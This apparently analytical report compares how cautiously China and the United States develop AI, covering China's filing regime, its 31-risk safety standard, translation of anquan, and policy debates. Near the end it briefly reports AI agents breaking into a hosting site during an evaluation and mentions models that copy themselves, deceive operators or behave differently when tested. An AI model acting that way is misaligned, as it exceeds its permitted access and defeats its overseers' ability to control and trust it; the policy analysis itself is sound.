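# Is China less cautious than the United States in developing AI?

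## What would count as caution in AI development?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and American officials and analysts often describe China as the less careful of the two. On this view, Chinese companies, regulators or soldiers will accept untrustworthy or poorly tested AI systems where their American counterparts would wait. This matters because, if the view is right, the United States might hand the lead to a less careful rival by slowing down. Staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, met OpenAI and other American companies in autumn 2026. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

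A whole country's caution is hard to judge because its government, companies and military may not behave alike. The largest American AI companies, for example, let government staff examine their models even though federal law requires little testing.

Caution here means accepting delay, expense or lost capability to lower the chance of harm. Its counterpart, risk tolerance, is how much chance of harm a government, company or military accepts in return for an expected benefit. A company that keeps a finished product off the market for two months gives up much more than one that runs an inexpensive test its model was sure to pass.

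### Five yardsticks

Checks required by law are the easiest to compare because the texts are mostly public. In China, a provider must submit a public generative AI service to the regulator before launch, a step called filing. The United States has no federal equivalent. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). These rules don't show what companies do in practice. CSET, a research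 centre at Georgetown University, wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how far Chinese companies would follow national standards for generative AI in their rush to build new models.

Safety tests that have been carried out would be better evidence, but they are the evidence outsiders see least. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can cause a given harm or resists being used for it. The number of evaluations shows little about caution unless we also know what they measured. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that Chinese institutes were testing for harms ranging from answers that damage the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality and nature of the work were "sometimes unclear".

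Published tests are a separate measure of caution. Many developers release a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Publication lets other people check the method and find fault with it, so a developer that publishes bad results about its own product accepts a disadvantage. But publication can also be good advertising, and a long report is not necessarily thorough.

Developers' behaviour when a model is released and in use probably deserves the most weight, because holding a model back costs money. The evidence includes delays, limits on who may use a model, withdrawals, and how a model responds when outsiders test it. But it can be hard to tell who made a decision and why. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's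 Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries could get round its safeguards. The ban is evidence of the government's fear of foreign misuse, but poor evidence of whether Anthropic would have restricted the model by itself.

Stated attitudes to risk are the weakest of the five, because they are easy to profess and sound much alike in both countries. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China would balance development and security and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Two months later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in the news for saying that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance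 Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported both remarks. Some Chinese scientists go much further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. But Yao does not set policy, and Singer and colleagues think the state backs his circle mainly because it wants a place in international talks.

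### Three traps

*AI tests may take place without being published.* The clearest examples are American. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, working with the national laboratories, has run Top Secret tests of whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons, Asia Society reports. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause publication of its model evaluations. As of November, CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the White House had not yet released the testing framework it finished in August. Anyone judging US government testing in late 2026 by its publications might conclude that it had mostly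 ended.

Chinese developers may also do safety work that they don't publish. Chinese AI companies have their own internal safety benchmarks, according to the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, and CSET has noted that the country's standards-setting body has become less transparent. It is best to treat a missing report as an unknown and to give little credit for unpublished tests, because outsiders cannot judge their quality.

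*A less capable model may need fewer tests.* Frontier risks are large-scale harms from advanced models, namely help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of human control. They come mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A developer whose model cannot yet help anyone make a weapon has little reason to test extensively for that ability or to keep the model off the market. American policy also distinguishes models by capability. The June order applies only to "covered frontier models", and a classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models those are.

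If a Chinese company reports fewer weapons-related tests than an American one, it may be less cautious, or its model may be weaker. Comparing models of similar ability, or checking whether a company tests more as its models improve, can help distinguish these explanations. But a weak model doesn't excuse running no tests, because a developer has to run some to find out that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

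*Strict rules on political content are poor evidence of caution about weapons or loss of control.* China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires safety evaluations, but Singer and colleagues describe their main purpose as preventing politically sensitive output. A later national standard names 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies had helped to write, and found that they present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Its staff then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave template answers about the government's good work and named no programmes; Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but also praised official initiatives. The developers had evidently worked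 on how their models handle this subject, but the exercise did not test whether the same models would help someone culture a pathogen.

Chinese rules cover more than politics. According to CSET, an earlier version of the standard also named algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which regulators elsewhere would recognise as concerns. Official guidance from 2025 lists chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control. A state that can make companies pass a political test before launch could also make them test for other dangers. The American order also has a narrow focus. It deals mainly with cyber risks, and Asia Society doubts that a process built for cyber defence would catch other kinds.

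### What *anquan* means

Much of the evidence about China reaches English readers in translation, and its central word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a distinction in which safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, argues that Chinese engineers know the difference but have no easy way to write it down.

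His example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a remedy for every hazard they have identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car detects an object. This security failure defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call both safety and security problems *anquan*, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

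English speakers attach a lot of meaning to the choice between "safety" and "security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Ordinary Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security".

Translation can therefore make the two countries appear to agree when they may not. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*. The official English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign that leading developers in both countries agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had also contributed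 to the standard that lists socialist values first, and that the pledge probably used the word in the same sense. This is a fair warning, but helping to draft the standard doesn't prove that the companies meant the same thing when they signed the pledge.

Because Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", translation can also hide agreement. A Chinese think tank's white paper, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mentions Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk under the heading of "security". An American reader looking for Chinese views on AI safety could easily miss it. Translators have no agreed rule for choosing between the two English words. The Chinese drafters of one standard used "security" in its English title, while CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* translates the same word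 as "safety" in most places.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared the use of *anquan* and "safety" in official Chinese and American policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They scored how strongly words cluster within 15 words of one another. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability", "testing", "rights", "threateningness" and "filing". In the American texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments regulate different objects under one vocabulary. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from word counts, especially as the American texts include a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. The paper is still useful for showing that *anquan* in Chinese policy tends to appear near terms for social stability and for procedures that a provider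 must complete, so it helps to check which harms a document lists before deciding what sort of safety it is about.

### Who can demand a test

Of the eight bodies that come up repeatedly in this dispute, only the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can clearly make a developer pass a check before launch. It regulates online content, data security and algorithms, and its filing system is the main clearance a generative AI service needs. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the CAC puts political content first.

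The other Chinese bodies write rules, run tests or give advice. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the standards and guidance that define *anquan* in detail. It wrote the 2025 guidance on weapons misuse and loss of control with the national computer emergency centre. CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, evaluates models but has no licensing power. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, that represents China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself. Concordia AI, the consultancy whose staff toured American companies, helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory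 write a framework for managing frontier risks but has no official authority.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has the most expertise in testing models of any body in the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. UK AISI also tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and it too has no power to license them.

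In both countries, the people who know most about testing models tend to lack the power to act on what they find, while the agencies with power were built for other work. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The US National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington than CAISI but less experience judging how models behave outside cyber operations. In China, the CAC can stop a launch, but no body with that kind of authority specialises in frontier risks. Asia Society also thinks that Chinese institutes lack the links with security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions. That judgement is less certain than the rest, because a secret testing programme would be hard to detect from outside.

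A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026 would narrow the gap in American oversight by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, though MeriTalk notes an exception if the government doesn't finish its review in time. The bill is still in committee. For now, CAISI evaluations are voluntary examinations by specialists, whereas Chinese clearance means that a service has satisfied a regulator concerned mainly with information.

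## Why do some analysts expect China to take greater risks?

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023) argued that China's government takes large risks with AI despite having strict rules for releasing it. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They gave four reasons. China has a long record of technological disasters. Its officials hide bad news, which makes accidents worse. Its people hear little about past disasters and are unusually optimistic about new technology. China is also trying to overtake the United States, and they think that challengers usually take more risks than incumbents.

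They wrote about accidents that could happen soon rather than fears of superhuman AI. Their examples included AI helping to create a new pathogen, and a cyberattack spreading far beyond its target, as Russia's NotPetya attack did in 2017. They acknowledged that China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises", so the argument depends on how China has handled other technologies and whether it will handle AI the same way.

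### Disasters and cover-ups

Drexel and Kelley's best evidence is China's history of covering up public health crises. In the 1990s at least one million people in China caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports to protect their careers. Many of those officials were later promoted. The government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health measures to prevent a repeat, but it did not admit that COVID-19 could spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019.

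These cases show how Chinese officials behaved after something went wrong. SARS and COVID-19 are weaker evidence of how cautious officials are beforehand. Unless the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, which Drexel and Kelley think is possible, nobody chose to risk an outbreak in order to gain something.

The case of He Jiankui is a closer comparison to AI. In 2018 He, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose embryos he had altered in secret. Drexel and Kelley write that he at first received high praise in China, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry. He went to prison, but they argue that he has since resumed his research and that new Chinese legislation leaves loopholes for similar experiments. One scientist working in secret is weak evidence of a national attitude, and the official response could support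 either view.

Drexel and Kelley treat American disasters differently from Chinese ones. Their main American example is the derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in Ohio in February 2023. They present it as a case of learning because state legislators were working on new safety rules. China's toxic toothpaste of 2007, poisoned infant formula of 2008 and high-speed train collision of 2011 also led to promises of reform, but they count these as failures to learn, without giving accident figures from before and after. They blame Chinese nuclear tests for nearly 200,000 premature deaths but don't mention the American tests in Nevada. They do warn that the United States faces a high risk of damaging AI failures because it builds the most advanced systems.

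So the list can't show that China has more technological disasters for its size than the United States. A proper comparison would need accident rates for the same industries and years in both countries, and censorship would make the Chinese figures too low. But censorship also supports Drexel and Kelley's argument, whatever the true number of accidents, because if reporters can't cover an accident, other companies can't learn from it and the public can't demand a remedy.

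### Public optimism about AI

Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI in the world. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that the gap between Chinese and American respondents was still wide in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But the two publics appear to hold similar views on regulation. The table shows these results alongside a Chinese survey that the Jamestown Foundation published in 2024 and the American poll by Harris and MITRE that Jamestown used for comparison.

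| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (Ipsos, 2022) | nearly 80% | 35% |
| AI is more beneficial than harmful (AI Index, 2026) | over 85% | under 45% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85.3% (2024) | 82% (2022) |

People can think that AI does more good than harm and still be unwilling to accept accidents. The figures on regulation also need care, because wording matters a good deal. When Monmouth University asked Americans in January 2023 about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, only 55 per cent supported it. The Chinese survey asked whether "the Chinese government" should regulate AI, and some respondents may not have felt free to say no. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent".

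In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley likewise said that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the real worry is its causes, including censorship and a loose safety culture. But if censorship leaves the Chinese public unable to demand change, public opinion can't explain much about how many risks the government takes. Optimism would have to influence risk-taking through the engineers and executives who build AI. The 2023 essay's main evidence about them is a remark by Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, that Beijing will accept risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

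The optimism may also be mixed with fear. Asterisk suggests that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, enthusiasm for AI and fear of it can look the same from outside. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* makes a similar point about the whole country. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds that fear of losing work to AI has "shot up" in China over the past two years, among ordinary people and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. In 2023 Kelley did not expect Chinese attitudes to darken "anytime soon", but they already have on jobs, at least.

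### Does being behind lead a country to take more risks?

Drexel and Kelley give few examples for their claim about challengers. One is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise quickly, which led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Another is the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, during which a rocket hit a Chinese town. They also cite the one-child policy, though it was hardly an attempt to catch up with other countries.

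*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) provides a better test because it tracks AI policy itself as Beijing's confidence rose and fell. From 2017 to early 2020, when China's leaders thought they were catching up, they invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. By 2020, many in the party believed that China had largely caught up and was perhaps ahead in some areas. The government then regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and fined the technology company Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, and the government eased its controls again.

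China loosened its 2023 regulation on generative AI before finalizing it. The first draft, in April, would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which is effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, argued for looser rules in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

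This supports part of the latecomer argument, since Beijing relaxed its rules when it felt behind. But those rules mostly governed information, not the kind of accident that Drexel and Kelley fear. Chinese officials paid more attention to larger dangers in those years. Chinese representatives attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and in July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, although little visible action followed for months.

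Singer and Sheehan's account also suggests that China's appetite for risk can change. Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders have been confident in Chinese AI but worried about a weak economy. Their level of confidence in AI and the state of the economy had previously pushed policy in the same direction, and Singer and Sheehan now find Beijing harder to predict.

Engineers at China's top laboratories think they are months or more behind their American counterparts, and some see an existential threat as a distant concern, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things". Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are trying to speed up. Like American companies, they are working on recursive self-improvement, the use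 of AI to build better AI. But they have limited computing power, and they think the point at which this process might escape human control is a long way off.

Developers who believe this think the danger hasn't arrived yet, so they aren't knowingly taking greater risks to catch up. They could be mistaken, and their belief becomes harder to defend as their models improve. Chan himself considers the best Chinese models nearly as powerful as the American ones and likely to pose many of the same risks.

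A country in the lead may also take risks to stay there. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes American officials to this effect, including Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making Washington look bad, but it was relaying remarks that Reuters had reported. Drexel and Kelley's claim that incumbents are more averse to risk doesn't account for this pressure to stay ahead.

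### The party's own reasons for caution

The Communist Party's desire for control could also make China more careful, since a party that polices the internet so closely has its own reasons to prevent AI that it can't control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out these worries in September 2026 in a magazine managed by the CAC, the internet regulator. He began with threats to the party's rule, writing that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and widen social divisions. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that he also warned of AI finding flaws in computer systems and writing malware to exploit them. His remedies included stronger party leadership, tighter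 management of data and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing AI development.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026) treats Chen's article as the best evidence that the two countries are having different arguments. Americans argue about safety and speed, and about how much evidence a developer should have before deploying a model. Chinese officials argue about control and speed, and their immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken the party's hold on information and social order. The security ministry and the CAC mostly argue for control, while the economic planning and industry ministries mostly argue for speed. The government wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

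Control and safety do overlap, because an AI system that copied itself or deceived its operators would alarm the party as much as anyone. TC260's 2025 guidance warned that AI might one day replicate itself and compete with humanity for control, and the 2026 update noted that AI is increasingly capable of deception.

But the overlap has limits. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may have become less strict because a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a politically awkward answer doesn't spread as a viral post does. That reasoning makes sense for censorship but not for biological weapons, where one good answer to one user could be enough to cause serious harm.

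China's confidence that it could control an AI crisis may be a weakness. Lily Kuo writes in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which summarises Kuo's reporting, the government also pointed to the pandemic lockdowns as proof that it could contain a major crisis.

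All of that depends on somebody noticing the problem and reporting it in time. Drexel and Kelley's history is hard to dismiss on this point, because local officials in the HIV and SARS cases had good reason to keep quiet. Officials today have career reasons to show that their regions are adopting AI quickly, which doesn't make them more willing to report its failures. Kelley points out that China gives whistleblowers essentially no protection.

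Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she discussed how a major security incident could turn the government against the open release of model weights. Judging by COVID-19, though, it would probably withhold information about what had happened. China could then be strict at home and still leave other countries without a warning.

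### What leaders and scientists said in 2026

Xi Jinping said in a speech in Shanghai in July that AI should "always" be under human control, and he repeated the point in Washington in September. SCSP asks whose control he means. In the Shanghai speech, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a veiled complaint about American limits on chip exports.

Chinese officials were much less receptive when the warning came from an American company. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the appeals by Amodei and other American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

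Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official replies to Amodei were overwhelmingly about how he had described China, so they don't show that Beijing had dismissed the risks. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and written of keeping a lead over "authoritarian regimes". In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also said that safety might require a slowdown, and the Chinese government made no statement. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the wider Chinese AI community as sceptical of a slowdown, but say that some influential members privately express growing concern about frontier risks.

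Donald Trump rejected restraint more bluntly. In September he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Before Xi's visit that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Going by the leaders' words alone, Trump sounded less worried than Xi, although neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump's tone has since shifted a little. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's account of the meeting adds little detail.

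That same week *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion. The article doesn't call for slowing down.

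Some Chinese experts have gone further and proposed specific checks. In June a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote on the news site Huanqiu that avoiding an AI "Chernobyl moment" had become urgent, citing the same disaster that opens Drexel and Kelley's essay. The scholar wanted developers of powerful models to publish standard safety reports and outside reviewers to repeat their tests, with stricter requirements for any model that could help with biological weapons. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

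In 2023 Drexel doubted that such people had much influence in China. They are easier to find now, but SCSP thinks they still have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Company leaders may have more influence. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article urging China and the United States to work together on AI safety, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, have recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

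## What checks does the law require before an AI system is released?

Legal duties are a better guide to what each government insists on than speeches and pledges, which don't bind developers. China's filing requirement has no federal equivalent in the United States, so on this measure alone China's government looks more cautious. But Chinese officials mostly check whether a chatbot will produce banned or offensive content. California's law deals with weapons and loss of control, although it lets developers choose their own tests.

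### Which services have to file

China's main regulation on chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven central government bodies, including the CAC and the police ministry, issued it jointly, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. Officials had softened it after scholars and companies objected to the first draft.

The Interim Measures cover services, such as chatbots, that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They also apply when a company offers its model through a programmable interface, which lets other businesses build the model into their own products.

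The company would be exempt if only its own staff used the chatbot. A service for customers abroad is also exempt. So is a university or company that develops a model for research, as long as the mainland public can't use it. In both countries, separate rules cover cars and medical devices that contain AI.

Of the services that the Interim Measures cover, only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have to file, meaning those that could influence large numbers of people, such as a general chatbot open to everyone. The model's abilities make no difference, so a company has to file for a mediocre public chatbot but not for a far more powerful model that it uses only internally. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, applies only to models with strong cyber abilities.

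### From application to launch

The Interim Measures rely on China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms for the filing procedure. Those provisions require a provider to file its details and a self-assessment within ten working days *after* its service opens. In practice, the CAC has turned this registration into an approval that providers need before they launch.

The company applies through the CAC's provincial office. It submits its own safety assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords, rules for the people who label training data, and user agreement. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the chatbot, and then pass the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision. A business that builds its product on a model the CAC has already cleared usually completes a simpler registration with the provincial office.

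The company does most of the testing itself, and the state checks its work. This gives the company a reason to choose easy questions, though it can't be sure what officials will ask when they try the chatbot. The Interim Measures don't list grounds for refusing an application, which leaves the CAC a lot of discretion.

The procedure can delay releases considerably. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the regulation, and they released several major products once it took effect, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Americans had been using ChatGPT since November 2022. The Chinese government accepted this delay even though it was worried about falling behind. This is good evidence that the government was cautious about information, but it shows little about how cautious the companies were, because they were waiting for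 the rules.

### What the safety assessment measures

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeds a technical document of the same title that TC260 issued in 2024. One catalogue of Chinese standards classes the new standard as "recommended", so it isn't binding by itself. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to persuade the CAC that its chatbot was safe.

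Companies that have to pass the assessment, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, helped to write the standard. The named drafters also include Zhang Linghan, the scholar who argued in 2023 that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. The companies' involvement is a reason not to assume that the pass marks are demanding, although companies often help to write technical standards, and engineers who build models know where they go wrong.

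The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight come under violations of socialist values. They include inciting subversion or separatism, and also promoting terrorism, violence and pornography.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or religious belief.
- Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and their physical or mental health.
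- Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy information" as anything that contains one of the first 29 risks. The company must sample each source of training data for such material before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It then filters the data and tests the model. The main numerical requirements are as follows.

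| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
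| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. It updates the list every week and its test questions every month. The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass mark are in the main text of the standard, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company may have more room to depart from them.

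If the company asks its chatbot the minimum 1,000 questions, the model can pass with up to 100 answers that contain any of the 31 risks. Human reviewers and software each check a sample of this size, and the model must pass both checks. In the refusal tests, it may answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 it should answer.

A hundred unsafe answers in a thousand doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations will go wrong, because the questions deal with the listed risks and most users ask about other things. The 90 per cent mark also applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters and other safeguards, so the finished chatbot should do better.

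A more serious weakness is that the pass mark covers all 31 risks together. For example, a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting separatism, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could give an unsafe answer to all 25 and still pass with 75 other failures. It might also pass the refusal test, because that bank needs only 20 questions on separatism. About 12 of them would appear in a sample of 300, and the chatbot is allowed to answer 15 questions it should refuse. CAC officials would surely notice a chatbot that always endorsed separatism, but an overall pass mark is poorly suited to risks where a single bad answer could do great harm.

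The standard also stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The questions the model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. So the developer has to train the model to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which may help explain the template answers the China Media Project received about Uyghur culture.

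### Duties after launch

Once its chatbot is open to the public, the company bears legal responsibility under the Interim Measures as a producer of the chatbot's content. It must label generated images and video, protect users' personal information and run a complaints system. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

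It also has to act against users who use the chatbot illegally. It may warn them, restrict their use or cut them off, and it must keep records and report the users. Reporting could help stop someone planning a violent crime, but it could also expose someone who criticised the government, since Chinese law treats inciting subversion as a crime.

Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithms work. The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

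Under the standard, the company should also repeat its safety assessment after every important update. This matters for a product that changes every few months, although the company does the new assessment itself.

### What the procedure leaves out

The list of 31 risks does not include help with making biological or chemical weapons. The closest entries are promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, and a general category for other content that the law prohibits. Under the standard, developers are also expected to make their models refuse "obviously extreme" questions, which should include a direct request for help making a nerve agent. A company could add many such questions to its tests, and a CAC official could ask some, but no binding Chinese rule in force appears to require either to do so.

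The assessment also mostly covers what a model writes, not what it could do with access to tools. Developers have to look for hidden backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, but they don't have to check whether the model can break into a computer system, copy itself or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The exemption for in-house use leaves a large gap. A developer could train its most powerful model and use it for months to write code or carry out AI research before filing anything, and could lose control of it in that time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The filing procedure would not have covered a similar evaluation at a Chinese company, because the agents would not have been serving the public.

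Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that once a company offers a model to the public, regulators can still review retrospectively how the company trained it. He added that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service. Many of China's leading developers release open-weight models, so this uncertainty could affect some of the country's most capable systems.

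### Framework 3.0 names the missing dangers

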